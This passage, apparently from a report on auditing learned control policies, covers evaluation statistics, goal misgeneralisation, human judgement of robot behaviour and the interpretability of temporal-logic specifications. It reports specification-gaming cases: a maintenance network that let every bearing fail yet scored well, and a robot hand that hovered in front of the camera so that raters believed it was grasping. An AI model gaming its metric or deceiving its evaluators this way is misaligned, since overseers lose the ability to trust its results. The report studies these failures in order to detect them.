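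Correlations this high do occur. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. The two runs in each pair shared a random seed, the number that determines all of a program's random draws, including those during training. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The estimated fall in wealth inequality was 0.039 on the Gini index. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the 44 runs were analysed as pairs, but −0.097 to 0.018 when they were analysed as independent runs, which leaves open whether inequality fell at all.

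This result came from a single simulator, and pairing does not always help so much. A cautious policy that repairs everything costs nearly the same for every component, while the cost of a risky policy depends heavily on luck, so the two costs may hardly correlate. As Sharma points out, a negative correlation makes paired runs less efficient than separate ones. The auditor must also set the random events for each component and year in advance. If the simulator draws random numbers in sequence as it runs, a single extra repair can shift the sequence, so that the two runs no longer get the same events.

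Pairs also help when the result is only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives 57 as the number of matched pairs needed to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. The number depends on how often one policy succeeds where the other fails.

An auditor who pays for every trial will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, this is a mistake, because checking after every run gives chance many opportunities to cross the 5% line. Snyder and colleagues use a running total that permits such checks. It starts at 1, and after each pair of trials they multiply it by

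1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and evaluators use earlier results to choose ξ, which is also between 0 and 1. They declare the new policy better if the total reaches 20. If the policy is not better, the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often they check. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.2 higher in every pair, the total grows by 10% per pair and passes 20 after 32 pairs. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

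### Failures too rare to see

Average cost can hide a rare disaster, so an auditor also needs to limit the failure rate. If a policy fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing *n* runs without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers: 29 clean runs to show a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The requirement soon becomes absurd. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that about three billion clean runs would be necessary to show a rate below one in a billion.

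A controller that fails once in testing can still be shown to have a low failure rate, but this takes more runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests learned controllers without access to their inner workings. Showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs without a failure, or 77 runs if one of them fails. For a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a single failure raises the requirement from about 3,000 runs to about 4,740.

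These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of actual use. A hundred bridges observed for 30 years do not amount to 3,000 independent runs, since one harsh winter affects them all. The count also restarts from zero if the developer retrains the network.

The auditor must also decide what counts as a failure. GS and colleagues count a run as failed if the controller breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task. If only broken safety limits counted, a controller could have a perfect safety record by ending every run immediately.

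### Blaming the wrong decision

A large enough test shows that a policy is bad, but not which of its decisions caused the bad results. People who have only a few results may change the wrong thing.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this in a naval game with 30 video-game players and analysed data from 26 of them. Each game lasted up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the player decided how many of five aircraft would defend a carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. Two learned controllers advised the player by chat, one on defence and one on attack, and each had data only from its own region. After two practice games, everyone played six games at three levels of difficulty. Players could always see running scores, but the final score combined the effects of up to seven rounds of decisions on two fronts.

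The advice was not optimal. The defence adviser favoured sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but sending them late and gradually was associated with higher scores. The timing of the attack mattered less, so after a bad game most players would have gained more by changing how they timed their defence. Instead, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They were much more likely to keep attacking early after a good game than after a bad one (p = 0.002). Heavy losses also pushed players towards more defensive play, although the best-scoring defence was one of the riskier ones.

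Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. That is plausible, but they inferred it from how people played and have not yet analysed the players' answers to questions about each adviser's mistakes. With only five aircraft, a player who correctly blamed the defence might still delay the attack to keep some in reserve. A bad score could also mean that the game was hard. Because no group got immediate feedback or had only one adviser, the experiment can't show that delayed feedback or the number of advisers caused the problem.

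The maintenance supervisor could easily make the same kind of mistake. When a component fails in year 15, the error may have been not slowing the wear in year 3, but the supervisor is likely to blame the decision to do nothing in year 14.

In an older experiment, people judged a plan before they knew its result. *Optimal Decision-Making in Mixed-Agent Partially Observable Stochastic Environments via Reinforcement Learning* (Ceren, 2018) describes a game in which 43 participants watched their drone fly a known route across a 4 × 4 grid. A hostile drone flew a fixed loop that participants could not see, and their drone lost if the two met. At several points in each of 20 trials, participants estimated their drone's chance of reaching the goal. Because both drones followed set paths, the experiment tested how people judge a plan rather than a learned policy.

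Participants had some idea of which routes were dangerous, initially estimating their chance of winning at about 33% on losing routes and 54% on winning ones. But their estimates rose as they went along both kinds of route, and on the longer losing route they generally grew more optimistic until just before the hostile drone caught them. Some of this optimism was reasonable, since every safe step leaves fewer chances to lose. Someone who had worked out the loop would have known not to be so optimistic, but each participant encountered that longer losing route only once.

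Ceren also tested whether people blame a loss on neighbouring squares as well as the one where it happened. This effect had almost no weight in the computer model that best matched their estimates, so the drone game offers little evidence that people misplace blame this way. They may do so less often when they can see where and when a loss happens than when it results from seven rounds of decisions.

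### The network that never maintained anything

Delayed results can mislead a learning program too, and sometimes the people who test it. In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) trained a deep Q-network to schedule maintenance for six machine bearings with one crew. They used wear records from real bearings run until they failed, which took between 515 and 2,803 ten-second steps. Each simulation lasted 8,000 steps. Each working bearing cost 1 per step to run, servicing one cost 25 and made it as good as new, and each failure incurred a penalty that the researchers varied from 100 to 10,000. For comparison, they used a search algorithm to plan the maintenance with no failures allowed.

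| Failure penalty | Network's cost | Network's failures | Planner's cost | Planner's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 | 6 | 49,176 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 13,534 | 6 | 49,176 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 37,534 | 6 | 49,176 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 66,856 | 5.7 | 49,176 | 0 |

For penalties up to 5,000, the network never serviced a bearing. This is clear from its cost, which is exactly the total of the six lifetimes, 7,534 steps, plus six penalties.

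An auditor who tested the network for 500 steps would have found nothing wrong. No bearing fails that early, and servicing one adds a net 24 to the cost, so over 500 steps no policy can beat doing nothing. The auditor could repeat the test 3,000 times and correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for runs of that length, even though all six bearings would fail in a full run.

A full-length test reveals the failures, but the network can still score well. All six bearings have failed by step 2,803, and the machines stand idle for the remaining 65% of the simulation. The network's average cost stays below the planner's until the penalty reaches about 6,940, because a failed bearing has no running cost and the formula does not charge for lost work. Lee and colleagues saved several versions of each network during training and kept the one with the lowest average cost in full-length tests.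 At any penalty below 6,940, that procedure favours a network that never maintains anything over one that prevents every failure as the planner does. A separate count of failures, or of hours in operation, would expose the problem.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the network learned this because later costs were discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, a failure that will cost 100 in 60 steps counts as only 100 × 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6 today, which is less than a repair costing 5. A program that compares the two will leave the component alone. The bearing network used a factor of 0.99, but its failures were much further away. At the start of a run, a penalty of 1,000 at step 515 counts as less than 6, while servicing the bearing costs 25.

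Discounting can't be the whole explanation, though. Two steps later in the example, the failure is 58 steps away and counts as 5.1, so repairing becomes the better choice. If a program can predict a failure and a late repair still works, discounting favors postponing the repair, but not skipping it. The bearing network received each bearing's remaining life as an input, so just before a failure the choice was between 25 for a repair and an almost undiscounted penalty for the failure. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 made little difference, and neither did multiplying the penalty by ten during training.

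Lee and colleagues call their explanation a heuristic and list other possible causes, including the way the network explored. Exploration seems a plausible cause. Even late in training, the program chose 5% of its actions at random from the seven available. These random actions alone would service each bearing about once every 140 steps, so few bearings would get old enough to fail. Training may therefore have included few of the failures that the network's own policy would cause once the random actions stopped. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and they trained only three networks for each setting.

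### When the simulator is wrong

An auditor can run a policy in a simulator as many times as necessary, at full length and on identical events. However, the results apply to the simulated world, and extra runs don't correct errors in it. If real components wear 10% faster than the simulated ones, they accumulate about 13 more units of deterioration over 20 steps, which is more than the 10.5 units a repair removes.

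Pairing helps if the error adds the same amount to both policies' costs, because the error then cancels out. But faster wear will probably raise costs more for a policy that repairs late than for one that repairs early. The simulator may then rank the two policies in the wrong order, and 40 pairs will make that wrong ranking look well established.

An auditor can look for such weaknesses by varying the simulator. GS and colleagues add increasing error to a controller's readings and actions, and report the range of conditions in which the upper bound on its failure rate stays acceptable. For the maintenance network, the auditor could also vary the rate of wear. These tests only protect against errors that someone thought to include.

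Otherwise the auditor needs some real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, match each real trial with a simulated copy and use the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulations:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the matched trials

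In an invented example, 10,000 simulated components cost 50 on average, and 40 real ones cost an average of 8 more than their simulated copies. Adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 58, and most of its uncertainty comes from the 40 matched pairs. In robot tests, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%. This modest saving disappears when the simulation doesn't predict the real results.

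A bridge owner can't wait 20 years for 40 matched trials, but old inspection records are a partial substitute. They show how fast real components wore between repairs, so an auditor can check the simulator against them before running its 3,000 tests. The records can't show what would have happened under a new policy.

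## Watching a policy and finding its faults

An accurate average cost measures how well a policy does in the simulator, but the auditor has to watch the policy work to learn when it repairs, what it ignores and how it responds to a bad reading. The auditor usually watches some runs, forms a view of the policy's aim, and uses that view to predict what the policy will do in situations they haven't seen. A policy's "aim" here means only the outcome its actions tend to bring about.

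Each step can fail separately. The runs may leave out the situations that would reveal a fault, and several goals may fit the same runs. An auditor who correctly identifies the policy's goal may still predict its behavior badly, because the policy may lack the skill to reach that goal.

### Two policies that look the same

Suppose a robot on a 5 × 5 grid scores a point for reaching a marked goal. During training, and in every run the auditor watches, the goal is in the top right corner. One policy moves sideways to the goal's column and then vertically to the goal. Another ignores the marker, moves right until it meets the wall and then goes up to the corner. Both policies make the same moves from each of the 24 other tiles.

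The table shows what happens after the goal moves, assuming the robot starts at the bottom left and the run ends when it reaches the goal.

| Position of the goal | Goal-seeking policy | Corner-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Top right corner (all observed runs) | Arrives in 8 moves | Arrives in 8 moves |
| Middle of the right-hand column | Arrives in 6 moves | Arrives in 6 moves, on its way to the corner |
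| Middle of the top row | Arrives in 6 moves | Never arrives |

An auditor who starts out thinking the goal-seeking and corner-seeking policies are equally likely should still think so after a million runs with the goal in the corner, because both policies would behave identically in those runs. A single run with the goal on a random new tile is more informative. Of the 23 such tiles, 7 lie on the corner-seeking route, so the corner-seeking policy would fail about 70% of the time. If the robot reaches the goal, the auditor can raise the probability of the goal-seeking policy from 50% to 77%. Two tests with different new positions would expose the corner-seeking policy about 92% of the time.

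Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the policy remains skilled but uses that skill to reach an outcome that only coincided with the intended one during training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained character often ran past it to the end.

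An auditor who already suspects that the goal's position matters can easily test this by moving the goal. In the maintenance problem, if every simulated component wore at the same rate, a network could time its repairs by age instead of condition, and nobody would notice until a component wore unusually fast. A real system has many features that never varied in training. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, so the auditor has to guess which ones to try.

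### What observers read into a robot's behaviour

The grid example assumes that the auditor keeps both explanations in mind, but people who watch a robot tend to settle on an explanation of what it wants and knows. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied these explanations by showing 34 online participants videos of two simulated robots as they learned. A cleaning robot had to cross a room on an 8 × 8 grid, pick up dirt and avoid vases. A robot arm had to push a box of medication across a table to a target. In this continuous-control task, the arm's movements could take any value within a range. Each participant watched both robots at early, middle and late stages and answered questions about each robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning.

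The participants judged progress well. They rated the cleaning robot as further ahead early on and the arm as further ahead later, which matched the rewards the two robots were collecting.

Their explanations were less reliable. In a preliminary study with nine people, one observer thought the robot wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward contained nothing about safety. A robot that earns its reward at the exit will avoid holes anyway, because falling into one ends the run. The explanation therefore fits the robot's behavior in that grid, but it also predicts that the robot would avoid dangers that don't end the run, which nothing in its training would make it do.

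Participants in the main study similarly inferred too much about what the robot knew. One wrote that the cleaning robot had learned what furniture is, and another that it had divided the room into four quadrants. The robot used a table that stored a value for each action in each situation it had met in one particular room. If someone moved a vase onto its usual route, the trained robot would very probably run straight into it, whereas an observer who thought it had a concept of furniture would expect it to go round.

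People watching the early videos often remarked that a robot lacked knowledge, but these remarks had almost disappeared by the last videos. An auditor normally sees a finished policy, at the stage when its behaviour prompts the fewest doubts.

Hilpert and colleagues did not ask participants to predict behaviour in a changed room, and did not score their explanations as right or wrong. The questionnaire also asked directly what goals and knowledge the robot had, which invites people to name some. However, in the preliminary study, people who watched the learning process in six short clips made about three times as many statements as people who watched it in two long videos, which is a useful hint for anyone designing an audit.

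### The hand in front of the camera

People can misjudge what a policy is doing when they see it from a poor angle. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing a reward for each task. People compared pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked better, and a second network learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The viewers saw the scene from only one angle and could not judge depth. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick lines to the scene as depth cues.

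A mistake like this is worse than an occasional misjudgement. Once viewers approve of a hand that blocks the view, training rewards that position and the robot returns to it. An auditor who watches through the same camera will probably approve too, however many clips they see. A second camera or a sensor that measures the force on the fingers would immediately reveal the mistake. An auditor should therefore have at least one source of information that was not used in training.

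### Choosing which moments to show

Nobody can watch 250,000 simulated lifetimes, and in most years of most lifetimes little happens. One way to find moments worth watching is to measure how much the choice of action matters in each state *s*:

I(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

Here the maximum and minimum run over the available actions *a*. If all actions lead to about the same expected result, I(*s*) is small and the auditor can skip the moment. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir built a method called Highlights on this idea in 2018. It runs the policy, keeps the states with the highest importance and shows a short clip around each. In their user study, people comparing programs that played Pac-Man assessed the programs' abilities more accurately from Highlights clips than from clips chosen without regard to importance.

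The maintenance problem shows a weakness in the formula. The table repeats the invented cost estimates from the start of the report and adds invented estimates for a component close to failure.

| | Do nothing | Slow the wear | Repair | Replace | I(*s*) | Gap between the best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine year | 31 | 30 | 28 | 118 | 90 | 2 |
| Close to failure | 160 | 161 | 40 | 130 | 121 | 90 |

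In the routine year, the importance of 90 comes almost entirely from replacement, which nobody would consider. The formula rates the dangerous year only about a third higher, although the gap between the two best actions is 45 times as large as in the routine year. The range works better in games where the worst action is a plausible choice.

A more serious difficulty is that the Q-values come from the network under audit. If the network fails to predict a breakdown, its Q-values for repairing and for doing nothing may be nearly equal just before the breakdown, and the summary will leave out the moment the auditor needs to see. An auditor can reduce this risk by estimating the values separately, for example by simulating each action many times.

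Importance also tends to be higher for sudden crises than for slow mistakes. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) notes that a strong program can recover from bad moves early in a strategy game, so all its early actions receive similar values. A highlights reel would probably skip a slow mistake such as failing to slow the wear in year 3.

The five people in that case study, who had all helped to build the program, chose their material differently, starting with games it had lost because errors were more likely to have contributed to those losses. In one game, the program forecast that its base would gain health between two decisions, which the rules don't allow. They suspected that the program had trained too little on situations in which the base was nearly destroyed, because these had become rare once it was winning most of its games.

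*ASQ-IT* (2023) lets an auditor describe a situation, such as a car in the second lane below another car, and see clips of what the policy does there. It was tested on simulated drivers that behaved normally until a particular event and then switched to a different policy, which in one case tried to hit other cars. An auditor who thinks to look for the event can find such a fault by searching, even if a fixed summary would have left the event out. The study had 13 participants, all of whom had taken a course in AI or machine learning. A group that small can show only a large advantage for one method over another.

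Most of these studies test whether people understand or assess a program better. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a more demanding criterion, how much an explainability method helps fix bugs.

### Telling whether an update helped

Developers often retrain a controller after complaints about its behaviour, and somebody then has to decide whether the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people do this. Its 280 participants watched a program move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The program gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for every step.

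In each of five rounds, participants marked actions they disagreed with and said what the program should have done. The system then picked, from a small set of policies trained in advance, the one that agreed best with all the corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the program worse. One group received each update automatically. The others first watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. They watched both policies on either the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board on which the two policies' scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call a salient contrast.

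A choice was correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards. Among people who received every update automatically, the new policy scored higher in 65% of cases, so always accepting the update would have been correct about that often.

Harmful updates were the difficult cases. Participants who saw the corrected board again chose correctly in only 42.0% of them, which is worse than chance, while those who saw the salient contrast chose correctly in 72.7%. The contrast made people better at telling harmful updates from helpful ones, not just more willing to object, since they also did slightly better on helpful updates.

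Replaying the same board is like testing the grid robot with the goal always in the corner. It shows whether the program has fixed the mistakes the user pointed out, and participants who replayed the same board were the best at judging the program's performance on it. But a change that fixes one board may cause problems on others.

Participants could not tell which display served them better, so a developer who chose a display by asking them would have had no reason to pick the better one. Average satisfaction was 4.98 out of 7 for the repeated board and 4.90 for the salient contrast, and participants rated the repeated board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the program.

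The system found the contrast by comparing the two policies' scores on many boards, but anyone who has those scores can average them to see which policy is better, without asking a person. The method is more useful when nobody has defined the right score and the auditor has to judge by watching. A designer could then look for situations in which the two policies act most differently, but this experiment did not test that selection rule.

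The largest difference between two policies can also mislead. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 10 points less on an 18th. The new policy is better by about 0.4 points per board on average, but the salient contrast shows only the 18th board. That board is poor evidence about the average, though someone auditing a bridge or a car may well want to know about such a failure first.

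### Faults found with After-Action Review

The methods so far change what people see, while After-Action Review for AI gives them a procedure for assessing it. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted it from the debriefings that military organisations use to assess their own people. A facilitator first explains the task and the program's objective. For each decision, the assessors then establish what should have happened and what did, suggest why, and write down what they have learned. Finally, they draw conclusions from all the decisions together. In further studies, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, reported that participants felt the procedure helped them organise their thoughts.

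Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no classes in AI, and assigned 33 to the procedure by coin toss. Everyone watched a learned program lose a game based on StarCraft II, in which two sides buy soldiers and try to destroy each other's bases. The replay stopped at two decisions, where participants looked for problems in a diagram of the program's planning. The diagram showed five of the 20 actions the program had considered, the situations it predicted would follow and its estimated chance of winning after each.

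It contained ten known bugs. In one, the program estimated its chance of winning at above 99% if it bought one marine but only 0.1% if it bought two. In another, it predicted that an enemy would have two soldiers of a type when the enemy could have produced only one.

| Average per participant | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
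| Share of reports that identified a bug | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The second row includes partial credit for people who located a bug but did not describe it fully. In the third row, repeated reports of the same bug count against the participant, so a low figure doesn't mean all the other reports were wrong.

The procedure helped. People who used it reported more problems, and a larger share of their reports were right, so they were not just objecting to everything. Khanna and colleagues say that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but this figure is an average odds ratio. The share of bugs they found was about three times as large as the share found by people without the procedure.

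Which part of the procedure made the difference is less clear. People who used it explained each of the program's decisions, proposed changes, had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found. They also spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the gain may come from the extra time, which an auditor could allow without any procedure.

Even with the procedure, the average participant missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and the task was easier than a real audit. The researchers had cut the diagram down to a part that contained all ten bugs, and had exaggerated some of them because people in pilot tests rarely noticed the originals. However, the participants were new to the program and had two hours, including a 30-to-40-minute tutorial.

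Several auditors together could find more bugs than one. If each of five people using the procedure independently had a 23.3% chance of finding any given bug, at least one of them would find it 73% of the time, compared with 34% for five people without the procedure. Real groups would probably fall short of both figures, because some bugs are hard for everyone to find. No participant without the procedure found bug 6, and adding more people like them might not have helped.

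Participants who did well often seem to have checked the diagram's arithmetic. One noticed that the picture showed six marines when, by the numbers, there should have been nine. Software can do this too. Khanna and colleagues had used scripts to find cases that broke the rules of the game, then confirmed them by hand. When a bug breaks a known rule, an automatic check is likely to be faster and more thorough than a person. An auditor's time is better spent on faults that no rule covers, such as a legal but foolish strategy, but this experiment didn't measure how well people find those.

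### When unfamiliar behaviour is not a fault

A network's departure from the usual maintenance plan is weak evidence of a fault, though an experienced engineer may take it as one. In the component problem, the networks that Koutas and colleagues trained never slowed the wear to prevent failures and relied entirely on repairs, except at the highest levels of measurement error. An engineer used to the reference policy, which slows the wear early on, would therefore object to them from the first few years.

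The objection would have some merit, since the networks did cost more. But retrained networks also differed from one another while costing about the same, so departing from a familiar plan does not necessarily make a policy worse. The tree search results weaken the objection further. When readings were accurate, tree search chose its actions in proportions closer to the reference policy than the network did, but it still cost more than the network.

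Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of poor policies and 70% of sound ones depart from the familiar plan. If the engineer gave a policy a 50% chance of being poor, seeing a departure should raise that only to 56%. The engineer can get better evidence by running paired simulations of the rest of the component's life, taking the network's action in one run and the familiar action in the other. If the familiar action clearly costs less on average, the departure was a mistake.

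People's opinions of a program can also differ from its results when they work with it directly. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played the cooperative card game Hanabi with two programs. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order. The maximum score is 25. One program, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules and, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), uses common human conventions. The other, Other-Play, is a learned program trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each participant played three games with each program without knowing which was which.

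Scores did not differ significantly between the partners (p = 0.709), although 29 people are too few to rule out a small difference. Participants' opinions of the partners did differ sharply. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, told TechTalks that participants hated the learned program (*Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds*).

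The three participants who reached a score of 24 in at least one game with Other-Play all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference, even though they scored higher with Other-Play. Over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Across all games, participants' ratings of how well the team was playing rose only slightly with the score (a correlation of about 0.28), and their ratings of the program's own play were not significantly related to the score.

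Experienced players judged Other-Play more harshly than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. For example, some versions of Other-Play use a hint about colour to signal that they will discard their fifth card, which no human player would guess. If the same holds for maintenance, the engineers best qualified to audit a network may also be the ones who most dislike its style.

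In Hanabi, though, unfamiliar conventions can be a defect. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learned programs from separate training runs, and the mixed teams scored barely above zero, although such programs can play well with copies of themselves. A program that repairs a bridge at an unusual time doesn't need a partner who understands the reason, but a supervisor who has to step in when something goes wrong needs to know what the program is likely to do next. The participants' complaints about Other-Play would therefore matter more when choosing a program for close supervision than when judging how well it performs alone.

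A later experiment with 241 people supports the view that people's preferences among AI teammates depend only partly on performance. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* found that a team's final score predicted those preferences less well than other measures, including how varied the program's actions were and how well it cooperated with other programs. Developers can calculate these measures before any person plays, so they could screen out programs that people are likely to reject, though a program that passes the screen may still play badly.

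## Checking explanations and formal rules

An auditor who watches a policy has to infer the rule behind its actions. Auditing would be easier if the developer could provide that rule in a form short enough to read, so some researchers write or learn policies as statements in a formal logic. Others keep the neural network and produce a simpler description of it. Experiments have given little support to an assumption common in both groups, that people who can read the description can also judge whether the policy is safe.

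### A formula and the paths it allows

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. A signal is any quantity that changes over time, such as a robot's distance from a wall. The simplest statements compare a signal with a number, and larger ones combine these with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. At time *t*:

- G[a,b] φ ("globally") is true if φ holds at every moment from *t* + a to *t* + b;
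- F[a,b] φ ("finally") is true if φ holds at one or more moments in that interval.

Another operator, U ("until"), requires one statement to hold until another becomes true.

Suppose a robot on a grid has 30 steps to reach a flag, and loses if it comes within one cell of an opponent who never moves. Writing ∧ for "and", the designer could require

G[0,30](distance to opponent ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,30](distance to flag = 0)

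The robot must always keep two cells away and eventually reach the flag. This rule is easy to check because it simply restates the aim. The rules that constrain a controller are often less direct and refer to positions or speeds. If the robot starts at X = 0, Y = 0, the flag is at X = 4, Y = 0 and the opponent is at X = 2, Y = 2, the rule might be

F[0,30](X = 4 ∧ Y = 0) ∧ G[0,30](Y < 2)

The shortest route, along the bottom row, obeys the rule and wins. But the rule also allows a route through X = 2, Y = 1, right next to the opponent. A controller bound only by this rule could take either route, so the rule is unsafe. Changing Y < 2 to Y < 1 would fix it.

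A rule is safe only if it excludes every losing path, so finding one losing path that it permits proves it unsafe, while finding a winning path proves very little. If the robot can move in four directions or stand still, there are 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible sequences of 30 moves. That is too many to check one by one, so a checker has to reason about whole regions of the board or look for the most dangerous path that the rule permits.

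### How well people check such rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann looked for evidence that people can do this (*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, 2023). They found 25 relevant papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, but none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. They then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems).

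Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a capture-the-flag board and an STL specification for the blue robots, which had to fetch a flag and bring it home. Some boards also had stationary red opponents. Participants chose among three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, at least one such plan loses, or no plan can meet the specification. They saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

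On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%, higher than the average participant.

The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. So unfamiliar symbols can't be the main obstacle. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either, but all were fairly short.

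Participants were wrong more than half the time about specifications that allowed a loss, but less than half the time about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous error for an auditor because it lets unsafe rules through. The accuracy figure may slightly overstate this problem, since someone who wrongly thought that no plan could meet an unsafe specification would still have rejected it.

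Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An owner who asks several experts and follows the most confident one would therefore gain little.

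Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, in which logic students and researchers judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better, as one would expect with only one sequence to consider. They failed to get clearly more right than wrong only when the sequence broke the formula.

### Making people show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning, the educational practice of having students work with material instead of only reading it, would help. Fifty-five adults each judged ten specifications for a robot that had to reach an objective within 30 steps without coming within one cell of an opponent. The researchers wrote the operators as words and stated the constraints as grid positions, because constraints on distance, like those in the first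 formula above, would have made the task trivial.

Two groups had to draw paths that obeyed a specification before they answered. They needed three winning paths to call the specification valid, or one losing path to call it invalid. In one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw paths.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
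|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These results leave out eight people who gave up on the task. Every group scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and the overall average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. With about 15 people in each, though, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 15 points or more, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing policies. Drawing paths might still help a little, but it took roughly twice as long.

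The drawings show why understanding a specification isn't enough to judge whether it is safe. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification, which means many people had misread it or ignored part of it. But when a specification was unsafe, participants who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that obeyed it. A participant could read the specification correctly, draw three winning paths and then approve it even though it also allowed losing ones. Hurley and colleagues think the exercise may have drawn people's attention to a few of the permitted paths. One participant took a more useful approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the specification would prevent it.

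The rise from 45% to 65% does not show progress, because the later experiment offered two answers instead of three. If guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, the averages still rise, from 0.18 to 0.30, but the game, the instructions and the treatment of people who gave up also changed.

Two patterns from the earlier experiment did not recur in Hurley and colleagues' study. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect, though only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve specifications is less well established than the low accuracy. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, as participants with more experience in science and engineering were more confident even in their wrong answers.

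Participants in both experiments were mostly novices, who had less than an hour to learn an unfamiliar game. A bridge engineer checking rules about bridges might do better, and Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who know the domain. But "winning" was a far clearer aim than a bridge owner is likely to specify.

People without training in logic can do well at an easier task. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants were highly successful at matching temporal-logic queries from ASQ-IT, the clip-finding tool, to descriptions of behaviour. ASQ-IT users only have to say what they want to see, so they don't need to work out everything a formula permits.

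### Flowcharts that improve people's own planning

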